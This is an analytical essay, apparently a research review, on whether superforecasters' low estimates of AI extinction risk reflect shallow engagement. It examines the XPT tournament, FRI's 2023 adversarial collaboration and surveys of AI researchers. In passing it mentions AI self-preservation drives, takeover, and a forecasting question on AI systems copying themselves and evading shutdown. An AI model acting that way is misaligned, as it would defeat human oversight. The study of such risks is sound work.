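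Even a complete record would not show why people changed their minds. Someone who spends two months with worried colleagues may be influenced by their company as well as their arguments, and news about AI may also change her estimate during that time. Researchers could account for the news by randomly choosing who studies the case and comparing them with people who don't. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the company, they could have some participants read alone and others discuss the same material in a group. Both groups would need equally good writing from each side, which someone might have to commission first.

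## How much each group engaged in 2022

The critics are right that the superforecasters came to the XPT with less prior exposure to the topic of existential risk than the experts. But there is no good evidence that the superforecasters also tried less hard during the tournament, and far fewer of them dropped out than experts.

### What participants had done before the tournament

In FRI's background survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Both differences are about 33 percentage points. In groups of 80 and 89 people, the margin of error for a difference that size is about 13 points either way, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

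These are still rough measures of exposure to the arguments about AI. Two hundred hours a year is about four hours a week, and more than half of the experts didn't report that much either. The question also covered only work, so a superforecaster who had spent evenings reading about the AI debate for a decade would have had nothing to report.

The question also wasn't specific to AI, so a nuclear specialist could count a year of work on arms control. The experts comprised 32 people who worked on AI, 15 generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. The 44% is about 35 of these 80 people, and the 48 experts outside AI could in principle account for all of them. That is unlikely, but the survey doesn't show how many of the AI experts had spent 200 hours on AI risk, let alone on alignment.

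Both sides of the dispute can use the meetup figures. People who go to effective altruism meetups have probably heard the case for AI risk, which supports the critics. But they have probably heard it from people who believe it, and may have gone because the cause already appealed to them. The other side says the same about specialists in general.

The superforecasters also varied a lot, which the averages don't show. One, who has a doctorate in machine learning, later defended low estimates by arguing that even governments acting together would lack the means to kill everyone, and that societies are slow to hand control of their infrastructure to new technology. He also objected that the case for AI risk assumes perfect malevolence. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume that, so he may have known more about how AI systems work than about why some people fear them. Technical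 training and exposure to alignment arguments therefore have to be counted separately, for both superforecasters and experts.

The tournament itself gave everyone a little exposure to the subject. FRI's background material on AI included seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The list told newcomers what others had estimated, but not why. It may also have influenced the answers. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others took the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme view and didn't want to go above it.

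### Who stayed until the end

By the end of the tournament, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups had started out nearly equal in size, but if those rates apply to the full groups, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained.

Staying in the tournament is a crude sign of effort, since someone can stay and do very little. It also may not reflect interest in AI. One participant who found the tournament a drag at times kept going because he had promised to, wanted the world to do more forecasting, and was being paid by FRI. Superforecasters, unlike most experts, were already used to spending their spare time on this kind of thing. Hours worked, comments posted and length of rationales would be better measures if they were broken down by group. FRI says participants exchanged millions of words, but that total doesn't show how much each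 group wrote.

The superforecasters were also supposed to learn about AI from the experts, but FRI brought the two groups together only in the later stages. One participant recalled that everyone had been working for months by then, and that FRI had dropped the first team stage's requirement to post on the forum. He thought this contributed to the failure to converge, though he considered other causes stronger, including the possibility that strong team identities had made people stubborn. If he was right about the timing, the superforecasters' lack of exposure persisted partly because the experts had stopped participating.

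A commenter on the results suggested that the dropout rates are also evidence about the kind of expert who joined. Signing up for months of forecasting is an odd decision for a busy specialist, and those who do it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. FRI could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire. Without that test it is speculation, but if true, it would be a selection effect in addition to the experts' choice to study AI risk.

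Any such effect on the headline figures would have come mostly from who signed up rather than who dropped out. FRI's median estimates of AI extinction risk include forecasts from 88 of the 89 superforecasters and 29 of the 32 AI experts, so they must include many people who later dropped out.

The medians therefore mix forecasts that people revised over months with forecasts that others made early and abandoned. The gap between the groups was no smaller among people who lasted until the survey after the tournament. The experts' median in that survey was about nine times the superforecasters', compared with eight times in the main results. If half-hearted participants had created the gap, it should have been smaller in that survey. Both medians were also lower than in the main results, so there is no sign that the more persistent superforecasters had become more worried.

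### What participants remember

Several participants have described the tournament in online comments, and many were disappointed. One reported that participation fell sharply after the first round, until perhaps 20% of the group was discussing anything and many questions had only two or three people answering. Another estimated that a third of the group had joined the discussion. A software engineer, who assumed that FRI had counted him as an expert, spent hours on research early on but procrastinated as the months passed. Another participant, whose team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often waited more than a week for teammates' feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came.

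Damien Laird, who also took part, suspected the format was at fault. He had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their minds, but he couldn't recall one in an asynchronous comment thread. He doubted that such threads were adequate for questions this complex, and throughout the tournament he wanted to set up calls where people could examine their assumptions. He recognised that calls would be hard to organise and would make the discussions harder for researchers to analyse. This problem would have hindered both experts and superforecasters.

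Some complaints are about the answers themselves. A teammate of Laird's recalled people giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One forecaster apparently predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another participant, who seems to have been on a different team, saw similar answers and got the impression that FRI's selection of superforecasters "had not been very strict".

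Another participant believed FRI had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one. He remembered a member of his group saying that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. He may have been wrong about his category, because FRI advertised on blogs and Twitter to find experts, not superforecasters. An unqualified recruit who came that way could just as well reflect lax screening of experts. The software engineer had applied after seeing the tournament mentioned on Scott Alexander's blog, and he couldn't understand why anyone would consider him a specialist in existential risk.

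Careless answers probably had little effect on the medians. Suppose the lowest 10 of the 88 superforecasters' answers to the AI question were worthless. If about two-thirds of all the answers lay within a factor of ten of the median, discarding those 10 would raise it from 0.38% to only a little over 0.5%. Discarding the lowest 30 would raise it to about 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. A few careless forecasters therefore can't explain the superforecasters' low median, but it could be explained if most of them had thought too little about AI.

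Other participants had better experiences. One found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, whereas McCluskey thought the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. A superforecaster recalled that his part of a mixed team had raised many theories about how humanity might die out, including through AI. Several of its members wrote detailed rationales, and he thought most of the others made an acceptable effort. He wrote that there was plenty of discussion about AI, but it didn't change people's minds. If he is right, at least some superforecasters heard the arguments about AI risk and rejected them.

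Not all the experts in these discussions knew much about AI. One, who joined as a biology specialist, admitted having little to contribute on the AI questions and going along with everyone else's forecasts. FRI's figure for AI experts excludes such people, but superforecasters would have met them in the mixed teams.

One participant broadly agreed with McCluskey about the quality of debate but disagreed about who lacked understanding. He thought the people worried about AI had only a superficial grasp of machine learning. In his view, they hadn't engaged with serious critics such as Quintin Pope, who has written a detailed reply to the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also thought the tournament worked well enough when people disagreed about the size of a risk, but badly on AI, where they disagreed about the basic nature of the problem.

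The person McCluskey had pointed to Judea Pearl's work on causality has since given his own account, in which he described a skeptical case with about a dozen steps that he thought would generally have to happen before AI could cause extinction. They include the arrival of AI systems more capable than humans, advances in robotics, political and military acceptance of a single powerful system, and a failure to monitor it. He suggested that skeptics and worried people differ mainly in whether they give each step something like 70% or 90%. That difference could explain a large gap in their estimates, since twelve steps at 90% each give a 28% risk, and twelve at 70% give 1.4%.

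This considered position suggests that McCluskey was wrong if he took one confusion about causality to be typical of the skeptic's thinking. The position is also open to Lifland's objection that multiplying many steps can make a risk look too small, particularly if some of the steps aren't necessary. The skeptic allowed that AI could be dangerous even if some of them didn't happen. But he wrote this in 2023, after taking part in both the XPT and FRI's follow-up study, so it doesn't show how well he understood the arguments during the XPT.

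These accounts show that effort was uneven and that some experts were as poorly prepared as some superforecasters, but they can't establish which group engaged more. The commenters were a small, self-selected fraction of the 169 participants, and they often commented under articles that already criticised the tournament. Each had worked closely with only a few teams, which may be why their accounts conflict.

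### Karger's replies and the outside evaluation

Ezra Karger could see more than any participant because he read the discussions as an administrator. He told Rodriguez in an interview that some were of very high quality, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He couldn't say how common each kind was, even though FRI had tried to analyse the rationales quantitatively. He saw high-quality engagement from every group and low-quality engagement from some people some of the time.

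On the broader complaint, Karger replied that critics can say of any study that its participants should have thought for longer. He believed the XPT had obtained more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these risks. Both points are reasonable, but they don't answer the critics fully. Most earlier studies only asked experts for a number, so it was easy to get more engagement than they did. And the critics' main charge, that one group knew much less about AI than the other, doesn't apply equally to every study.

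Karger considered the dropout rate a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. With so many experts gone, the tournament might have understated how much the whole group would have moved. He was less worried about the final estimates, because those who stayed hardly changed their views and he thought those who dropped out would probably not have changed theirs much either. His view of the dropouts is a guess, since nobody knows what they would have concluded. But even if he is wrong about them, the superforecasters' estimates aren't necessarily too low, because most of the dropouts were experts, and they might have moved towards the superforecasters.

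Karger conceded most about how FRI had recruited the experts. About 500 people applied, and FRI chose from those willing to spend four months forecasting. He called the result a convenience sample and said some of its members had ties to effective altruism and were perhaps younger than the experts people usually have in mind. In future he would prefer to start from a defined population, such as people who have published computer science papers, and invite a sample of them.

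He would also ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. Because of the dropouts, FRI had already planned to survey 100 experts for a later study of nuclear risk, and perhaps survey them again, instead of keeping them on an online platform for months. That makes it easier to keep busy specialists, but it loses the long exchange of arguments that was supposed to make the XPT informative.

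The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, also had the XPT report reviewed. It later used an AI model, Claude, to compare the original report with the journal version. According to Claude's comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but FRI had not acted on several larger suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that either Claude or the evaluators could be wrong.

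More statistical analysis would help with some of the comparisons, particularly those that depend on about 30 AI experts, but it would do less to settle the dispute about engagement. The differences in exposure and dropout are far too large to be due to chance, and no calculation can show whether volunteers resemble the people who never applied.

### The same gap on nuclear war

The groups are therefore known to differ in prior exposure, and critics believe this explains why the superforecasters worried so much less about AI. The forecasts for nuclear war cast doubt on that explanation. The nuclear experts' median estimate for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI was almost the same.

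Superforecasters were very likely familiar with the case for worrying about nuclear weapons, whereas critics think alignment was a strange new subject for them. They had earned their title mainly by forecasting geopolitics, and nuclear war has been a public concern for most of a century. They may have known less than the specialists about particular points, such as how far soot from burning cities would cool the climate.

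FRI had recruited only 12 nuclear experts, so the ratio is imprecise, and two similar gaps can have different causes. Still, the pattern fits a broader difference between the groups. Astral Codex Ten noted that the two groups began to disagree only on things that had never happened, including global nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. Karger told Rodriguez that participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others.

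One explanation he offered is that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. Another is that the risks are connected, since advances in AI could make biological or nuclear disasters more likely. If the gap mostly reflects different views about fragility, more reading on alignment might have left much of it in place. Critics who attribute the AI gap to unfamiliarity with the arguments need another explanation for the gap on nuclear risk.

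## The 2023 study in which skeptics spent a median of 80 hours

In April and May 2023, FRI gave a group of skeptical forecasters far more help with the case for AI risk than participants had received in the XPT. At the start, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%. Eight weeks later, after a median of 80 hours of work, it was 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that poor engagement doesn't explain the disagreement.

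The study ended seven weeks before Scott Alexander published his criticism of the XPT, so FRI can't have designed it as a reply to him. But XPT participants such as Damien Laird had already complained that discussion was thin, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote Alexander's version of this complaint when stating the hypothesis they tested. FRI announced the results in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

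In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### Whom FRI recruited

All 11 skeptics had taken part in the XPT and had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI picked people who had impressed its staff or other participants with well-argued forecasts and a willingness to collaborate, so the complaint that some XPT forecasters were careless does not apply to this group.

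The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. FRI expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It first took recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely, because critics had said the XPT lacked experts who could argue the case for AI risk well. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public track records on short-range forecasts.

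At least half of the XPT's superforecasters were eligible under the 1% limit, since their median estimate of extinction risk was 0.38%. The skeptics FRI chose had a lower initial median, 0.10%, even though they were estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome than extinction and should therefore be more likely.

### What the hours went on

FRI asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour for up to 10 hours a week, or 80 hours in total. The skeptics' median was 80 hours, so at least half of them reached or exceeded that limit. The concerned participants' median was 31 hours. Skeptics had extra reading and extra sessions with experts, but they also generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts and rationales.

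The reading was *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about how advanced AI could transform the world within decades. Open Philanthropy staff recommended further material on existential risk. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

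Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, or about three per person. Laird had wanted calls like these during the XPT.

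FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone spent about 10 minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four that FRI developed further.

The calls, expert sessions and crux forecasts account for only about 16 hours per skeptic. Skeptics spent the other 64 or so reading, debating on the forum and writing rationales. Not all of that was about alignment, because participants also had to consider questions such as whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year or whether major powers would go to war. A skeptic who worked 80 hours on the project may have spent far fewer on the arguments that critics say superforecasters have missed.

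Eighty hours is two working weeks, and people who believed the arguments were available to explain them during that time. But many specialists have spent far longer. Nearly half of the XPT's experts reported more than 200 hours of work on existential risk in a single year.

### How far the estimates moved

Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at the beginning and end of the project.

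| Group | | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics | After | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | After | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed a number only to correct a typo. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while their mean fell, so the group didn't clearly move in either direction. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so a small adjustment by one person could account for the rise.

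The concerned participants moved more consistently, with six lowering their estimates and none raising them. But three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One participant, who went from 60% to 30%, partly credited the shift in public attitudes that followed the recent release of GPT-4. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation.

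One of the other three had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The second had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that stops short of it, and so may have been no less worried overall. The third gave no reason. The fall from 25% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that talking to skeptics changed specialists' minds.

The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Part of that gap reflects how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1%, much higher than for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group's was 32%. Doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors therefore can't fully explain the skeptics'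 low estimates.

### Whether each side could state the other's case

Hours measure only effort, so FRI also checked understanding. In a survey at the end of the project, it asked all participants for each side's three best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues then compared the skeptics' account of the concerned group's arguments with that group's own account, and vice versa.

The concerned participants' own arguments fell under six headings:

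- Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.
- Past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology this new.
- AI is progressing quickly.
- Instrumental convergence is likely.
- Nobody knows how to solve alignment.
- Competition gives developers reasons to be careless.

The skeptics' summaries covered all of these except the first. In its place they gave the more general argument that powerful and poorly understood technology is inherently risky. The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned participants to mention the case for precaution, that an extreme danger deserves attention even if it is improbable.

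The omission could matter, because the skeptics' leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. Lifland objected to Carlsmith's report because this framing can make the risk look too small. If the skeptics never took in the opposite framing, they missed an argument that bears directly on how low their estimates were. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made this argument, so the skeptics may simply not have considered it one of the other side's best three.

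The concerned group's summaries had gaps too. They covered the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of steps needed, the lack of empirical evidence and the chance that people would control dangerous systems in time. They largely left out two of the skeptics' arguments, that AI systems might not want to harm people and that 2100 is too soon. The argument about timing turned out to be close to the center of the disagreement.

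Listing an argument is also easier than understanding it. A skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire wrote that an AI system was just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on malevolence. Claire may have had a good answer to that, but her remark by itself suggests she had misunderstood the argument. Another skeptic, Eve, summarized the concerned side much more carefully, as claiming that instrumental convergence is possible and perhaps likely under certain preconditions.

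FRI asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group. One skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

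Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. A harder test would be to mix the skeptics' summaries with ones by the concerned participants and ask other specialists to guess which were which. An even better test would be to have skeptics answer follow-up objections as a concerned person would, because someone who had only memorized the headings would probably fail.

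### What they disagreed about instead

Both groups expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. So the skeptics in this study, unlike many of the superforecasters McCluskey met in the XPT, weren't relying on the view that AI progress is hype.

FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe damage, and that people would still be needed for a long tail of tasks.

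The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were close. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. Rodriguez and Harris quote Ezra Karger's view that much of the disagreement is about timing.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the skeptics couldn't see why anyone would worry about AI. But the thousand-year question covered misuse and accidents as well as misalignment, so their 30% doesn't show that they accepted the alignment argument. A critic could also say that their answers don't fit together well. If machines outperform people at almost all cognitive work by 2100, the skeptics need to explain why humans would stay in charge for another 350 years.

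The skeptics also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps less than the concerned group did. They generally assumed that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Reading another essay is unlikely to resolve this kind of disagreement.

Evidence might move the skeptics more than arguments do. One crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 1%, about ten times its starting level. On this reading, the skeptics already knew the arguments and were waiting for real-world evidence.

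No single crux would do much to close the gap by 2030, though. The METR question was one of the best, but for a typical pair of opponents, learning its answer would narrow a 22.7-percentage-point difference by only about 1.2 points in expectation. Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 1% or higher, because that alone would justify a current estimate above 0.1%.

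### Waiting for other superforecasters

The most informative question for the skeptics was whether, by 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. For the concerned group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe had halved. The table gives each group's median estimates. FRI asked participants directly for their estimates assuming the event happens, and calculated their estimates assuming it doesn't.

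| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | Risk estimate if it does | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |

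If superforecasters as a group became worried and put the risk at 5%, the skeptics would raise their own estimates about tenfold, to 1%, so they would defer only partly to their peers. If the group hadn't changed its mind by 2030, the skeptics would lower their estimates to about a fifth of where they started. If these figures were one person's answers, they would imply that most of the skeptic's current estimate comes from the small chance that other superforecasters will discover a reason to worry.

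The table doesn't show that skeptics listen only to superforecasters. The question about alignment researchers concerned good news, and a skeptic already at 0.10% has little room to lower their estimate. To test this, FRI would have had to ask how the skeptics' estimates would change if those researchers became more worried.

Still, the answers affect how much we can conclude from the study. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and they could see on the forum that the others weren't becoming much more worried. If each of them took that as a sign that the arguments were weak, the 11 final estimates aren't independent. If a few skeptics had changed their minds early, others might have followed. The same applies to the concerned group, whose median would fall from its starting level of 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates.

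### How much the lack of movement proves

Karger went further than the written report, telling Rodriguez that he thinks the engagement hypothesis can be rejected. He added that readers may disagree after looking at the debates themselves. He said participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on these topics, and he saw no evidence that they would have agreed if they had spent 1,000. His range fits most of the skeptics better than it fits the concerned group, whose median was 31 hours.

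His question about 1,000 hours shows that the critics need to say how much engagement would be enough. Alexander had complained about a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. The 2023 skeptics also had only two months, but they spent them on AI, with assigned reading and direct access to specialists. If 80 hours of this is still too little, the critics' explanation could still be right, but it becomes much harder to test. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, though, so the lack of evidence that it would help doesn't show that it wouldn't.

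No skeptic finished above 2%, which is informative even with a sample of 11. If half of all similar skeptics would end up above that level after this much study, the chance of finding none among 11 would be about 1 in 2,000. If a quarter would, the chance would be only about 4%. These calculations assume that people make up their minds independently, which the answers about peers give some reason to doubt. Even so, the study is good evidence that most skeptics like these wouldn't become much more worried.

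It is less clear whether other superforecasters would react as the skeptics did. All the skeptics had already spent months in the XPT and finished with estimates below 1%. Superforecasters who were already persuaded by the arguments were ineligible. FRI also favored people who could defend their forecasts well, and someone who has written a careful case for a low number may be slower to abandon it than someone who had only guessed.

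The before-and-after comparison may also miss the effect of the reading entirely, because FRI assigned it as preparation for the project. If the skeptics finished it before giving their first forecasts, the initial 0.10% would already include any effect it had. The reading can't have raised their estimates very far, given how low they still were.

FRI had no control group of similar forecasters who answered the same question twice without the reading and debates in between, so news could have hidden an effect. For example, the arguments could have made the skeptics more worried while the political response to GPT-4 reassured them, as it did some of the concerned participants, and the two changes could have cancelled out. A control group would have shown the reassurance on its own.

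Failure to agree is also common in adversarial collaborations between people who know their subject thoroughly. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had completed one whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Those scholars usually had new data from a joint experiment, while the participants in the AI study had only arguments and forecasts, since no experiment could show what will happen by 2100. The AI participants' failure to converge isn't evidence that they were lazy, and it's only limited evidence that the arguments were weak.

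A hypothetical example shows how much these weaknesses matter. Suppose someone is 50% confident that shallow engagement explains the gap between superforecasters' and specialists' estimates. If it does, she sees a 20% chance that the skeptics won't change their minds after 80 hours of study, compared with 80% if it doesn't.

Her beliefs can be represented as 100 possible worlds. Shallow engagement explains the gap in 50 of them, and the skeptics keep their estimates in 10 of those. It doesn't explain the gap in the other 50, and the skeptics keep their estimates in 40 of those. Once she learns that the skeptics kept their estimates, 50 worlds remain. Shallow engagement is the explanation in 10 of them, so her confidence in it should fall from 50% to 20%.

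But that calculation treats the skeptics as typical superforecasters. If FRI picked people who were unusually hard to persuade, they might well have kept their estimates even if shallow engagement explained the gap for everyone else. Suppose the chance of that is 50% instead of 20%. Then 25 worlds where shallow engagement explains the gap remain, alongside 40 where it doesn't, and her confidence falls only to about 38%. She might also think firm skeptics are even less likely to change their estimates when engagement isn't the explanation. Raising the chance that they keep them in that case from 80% to 90% lowers the result slightly, to about 36%.

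A critic who thinks that real understanding takes much longer than 80 hours might put the chance of no movement at 70% even if shallow engagement explained the gap. Her confidence should then fall only to about 47%, so she would have learned almost nothing from the study. The starting point also matters. Someone who began at 80% and used the 50% and 80% figures, which allow for firm skeptics, would end at about 71% and could reasonably go on believing the critics.

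Choosing firm skeptics also meant that the study could support the critics more strongly than it could refute them. With the same 50% and 80% figures, a clear rise in the skeptics' estimates would have raised someone's confidence that the critics were right from 50% to about 71%, a bigger change than the fall to 38%. That rise didn't happen, so the result counts against the critics, but how much depends mainly on how differently a random group of superforecasters would have behaved. FRI didn't run the same eight-week study with such a group.

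## Do people who study the arguments longer give higher estimates?

AI researchers who know the arguments about AI risk tend to be more worried than those who don't. But results are much less consistent in studies that track the same people as they read or discuss the arguments. Newcomers became more worried after hearing a prominent advocate speak, while superforecasters and people who already knew the subject mostly changed their views little.

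Learning, selection and persuasion could each produce some of these results. If people learn something that matters, newcomers' estimates should move towards those of people who already knew it. If people who are already worried are more likely to study the arguments, the well-read would be more worried than others even if studying changed no one's estimate. If a speaker wins people over through confidence or social pressure without teaching them much, listeners should move towards whatever view they have just heard, and newcomers should move furthest because they know the fewest objections.

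### Familiarity and concern among AI researchers

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field's abstract understates this familiarity by reporting that only 21% had heard of the idea.

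People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

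About ten safety researchers, roughly 9% of the sample, could account for much of that difference. Most came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended, and almost all rejected the claim about turning AI systems off. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them agreed with the claim. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those eight agreed, then four of the other 17 did, or 24%. The gap between 24% and 41% could easily be chance in groups this small.

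People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Most respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. Many had evidently met the idea elsewhere or worked it out for themselves. Field's questions may therefore partly measure how close someone is to the AI safety community, where these terms are common. That makes selection a more likely explanation for the correlation.

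Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But his most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, so the same reasoning could attribute some of their concern to unfamiliarity with machine learning. Few people would conclude that learning more about it would reassure those respondents, and the inference that skeptics would worry more if they knew more safety research is weak for the same reason.

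*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, a much larger sample than Field's. As in Field's survey, participants who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates. The invitations described the survey only vaguely, which should have reduced the number of people who replied because they were already worried about AI. But that precaution can't remove the selection that happened years earlier, when some researchers found the risks worrying enough to keep thinking about them.

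In both surveys, a group's average estimate depends on how many of its members have taken an interest in AI risk. Neither survey can separate learning, selection and persuasion as explanations for this, so they don't show what would happen to a superforecaster's estimate if she took an interest because someone asked her to.

### An hour with an advocate at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed his case for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took audience questions for 13. Kestin raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, including that language models might be easier to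 align because they learn from human writing.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience, before and after the event, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

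The audience was very worried before Soares spoke. Its median answer was in the 40–60% band, whereas the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median of 5% to an almost identically worded question. The instruction to assume unimpeded development may explain part of the gap, and AI progress in the two years between the surveys may explain another part. But the people at Harvard had also chosen to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title. About half of them had heard or read no more than a moderate amount about the arguments, so selection can evidently produce a very worried group without years of study.

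Before the talk, audience members who knew more about AI risk did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew less. This differs from the pattern in the two surveys of AI researchers, but it is weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference, because newcomers who attend such a talk are probably more worried than other newcomers. That would hide any difference in the wider population.

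After the event, the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 chose the same band again. The changes depended heavily on what people said they had already known:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
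| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Selection explains why the audience's first answers were high, but not why the same people gave higher answers an hour later. All the groups started at about the same level, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers' answers rose more. The first answers were centred on 50%, so they had as much room to fall as to rise.

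These results fit persuasion better than learning. The newcomers started with about the same estimates as people who already knew the arguments, so if they had only been catching up, their estimates should have stayed about the same. Instead, by the end of the event, people with less prior knowledge tended to give higher estimates than people with more. The newcomers may still have learned something true and important, but they learned it mainly from one side, and people who had studied the subject for longer were less alarmed by the same hour at the event.

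People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But a one-sided case can also make people more confident, and nobody tested whether the audience understood the arguments better afterwards.

Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up. If experts were just as likely to move up as those who knew "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That is possible, but two people are too few to establish that experts responded differently.

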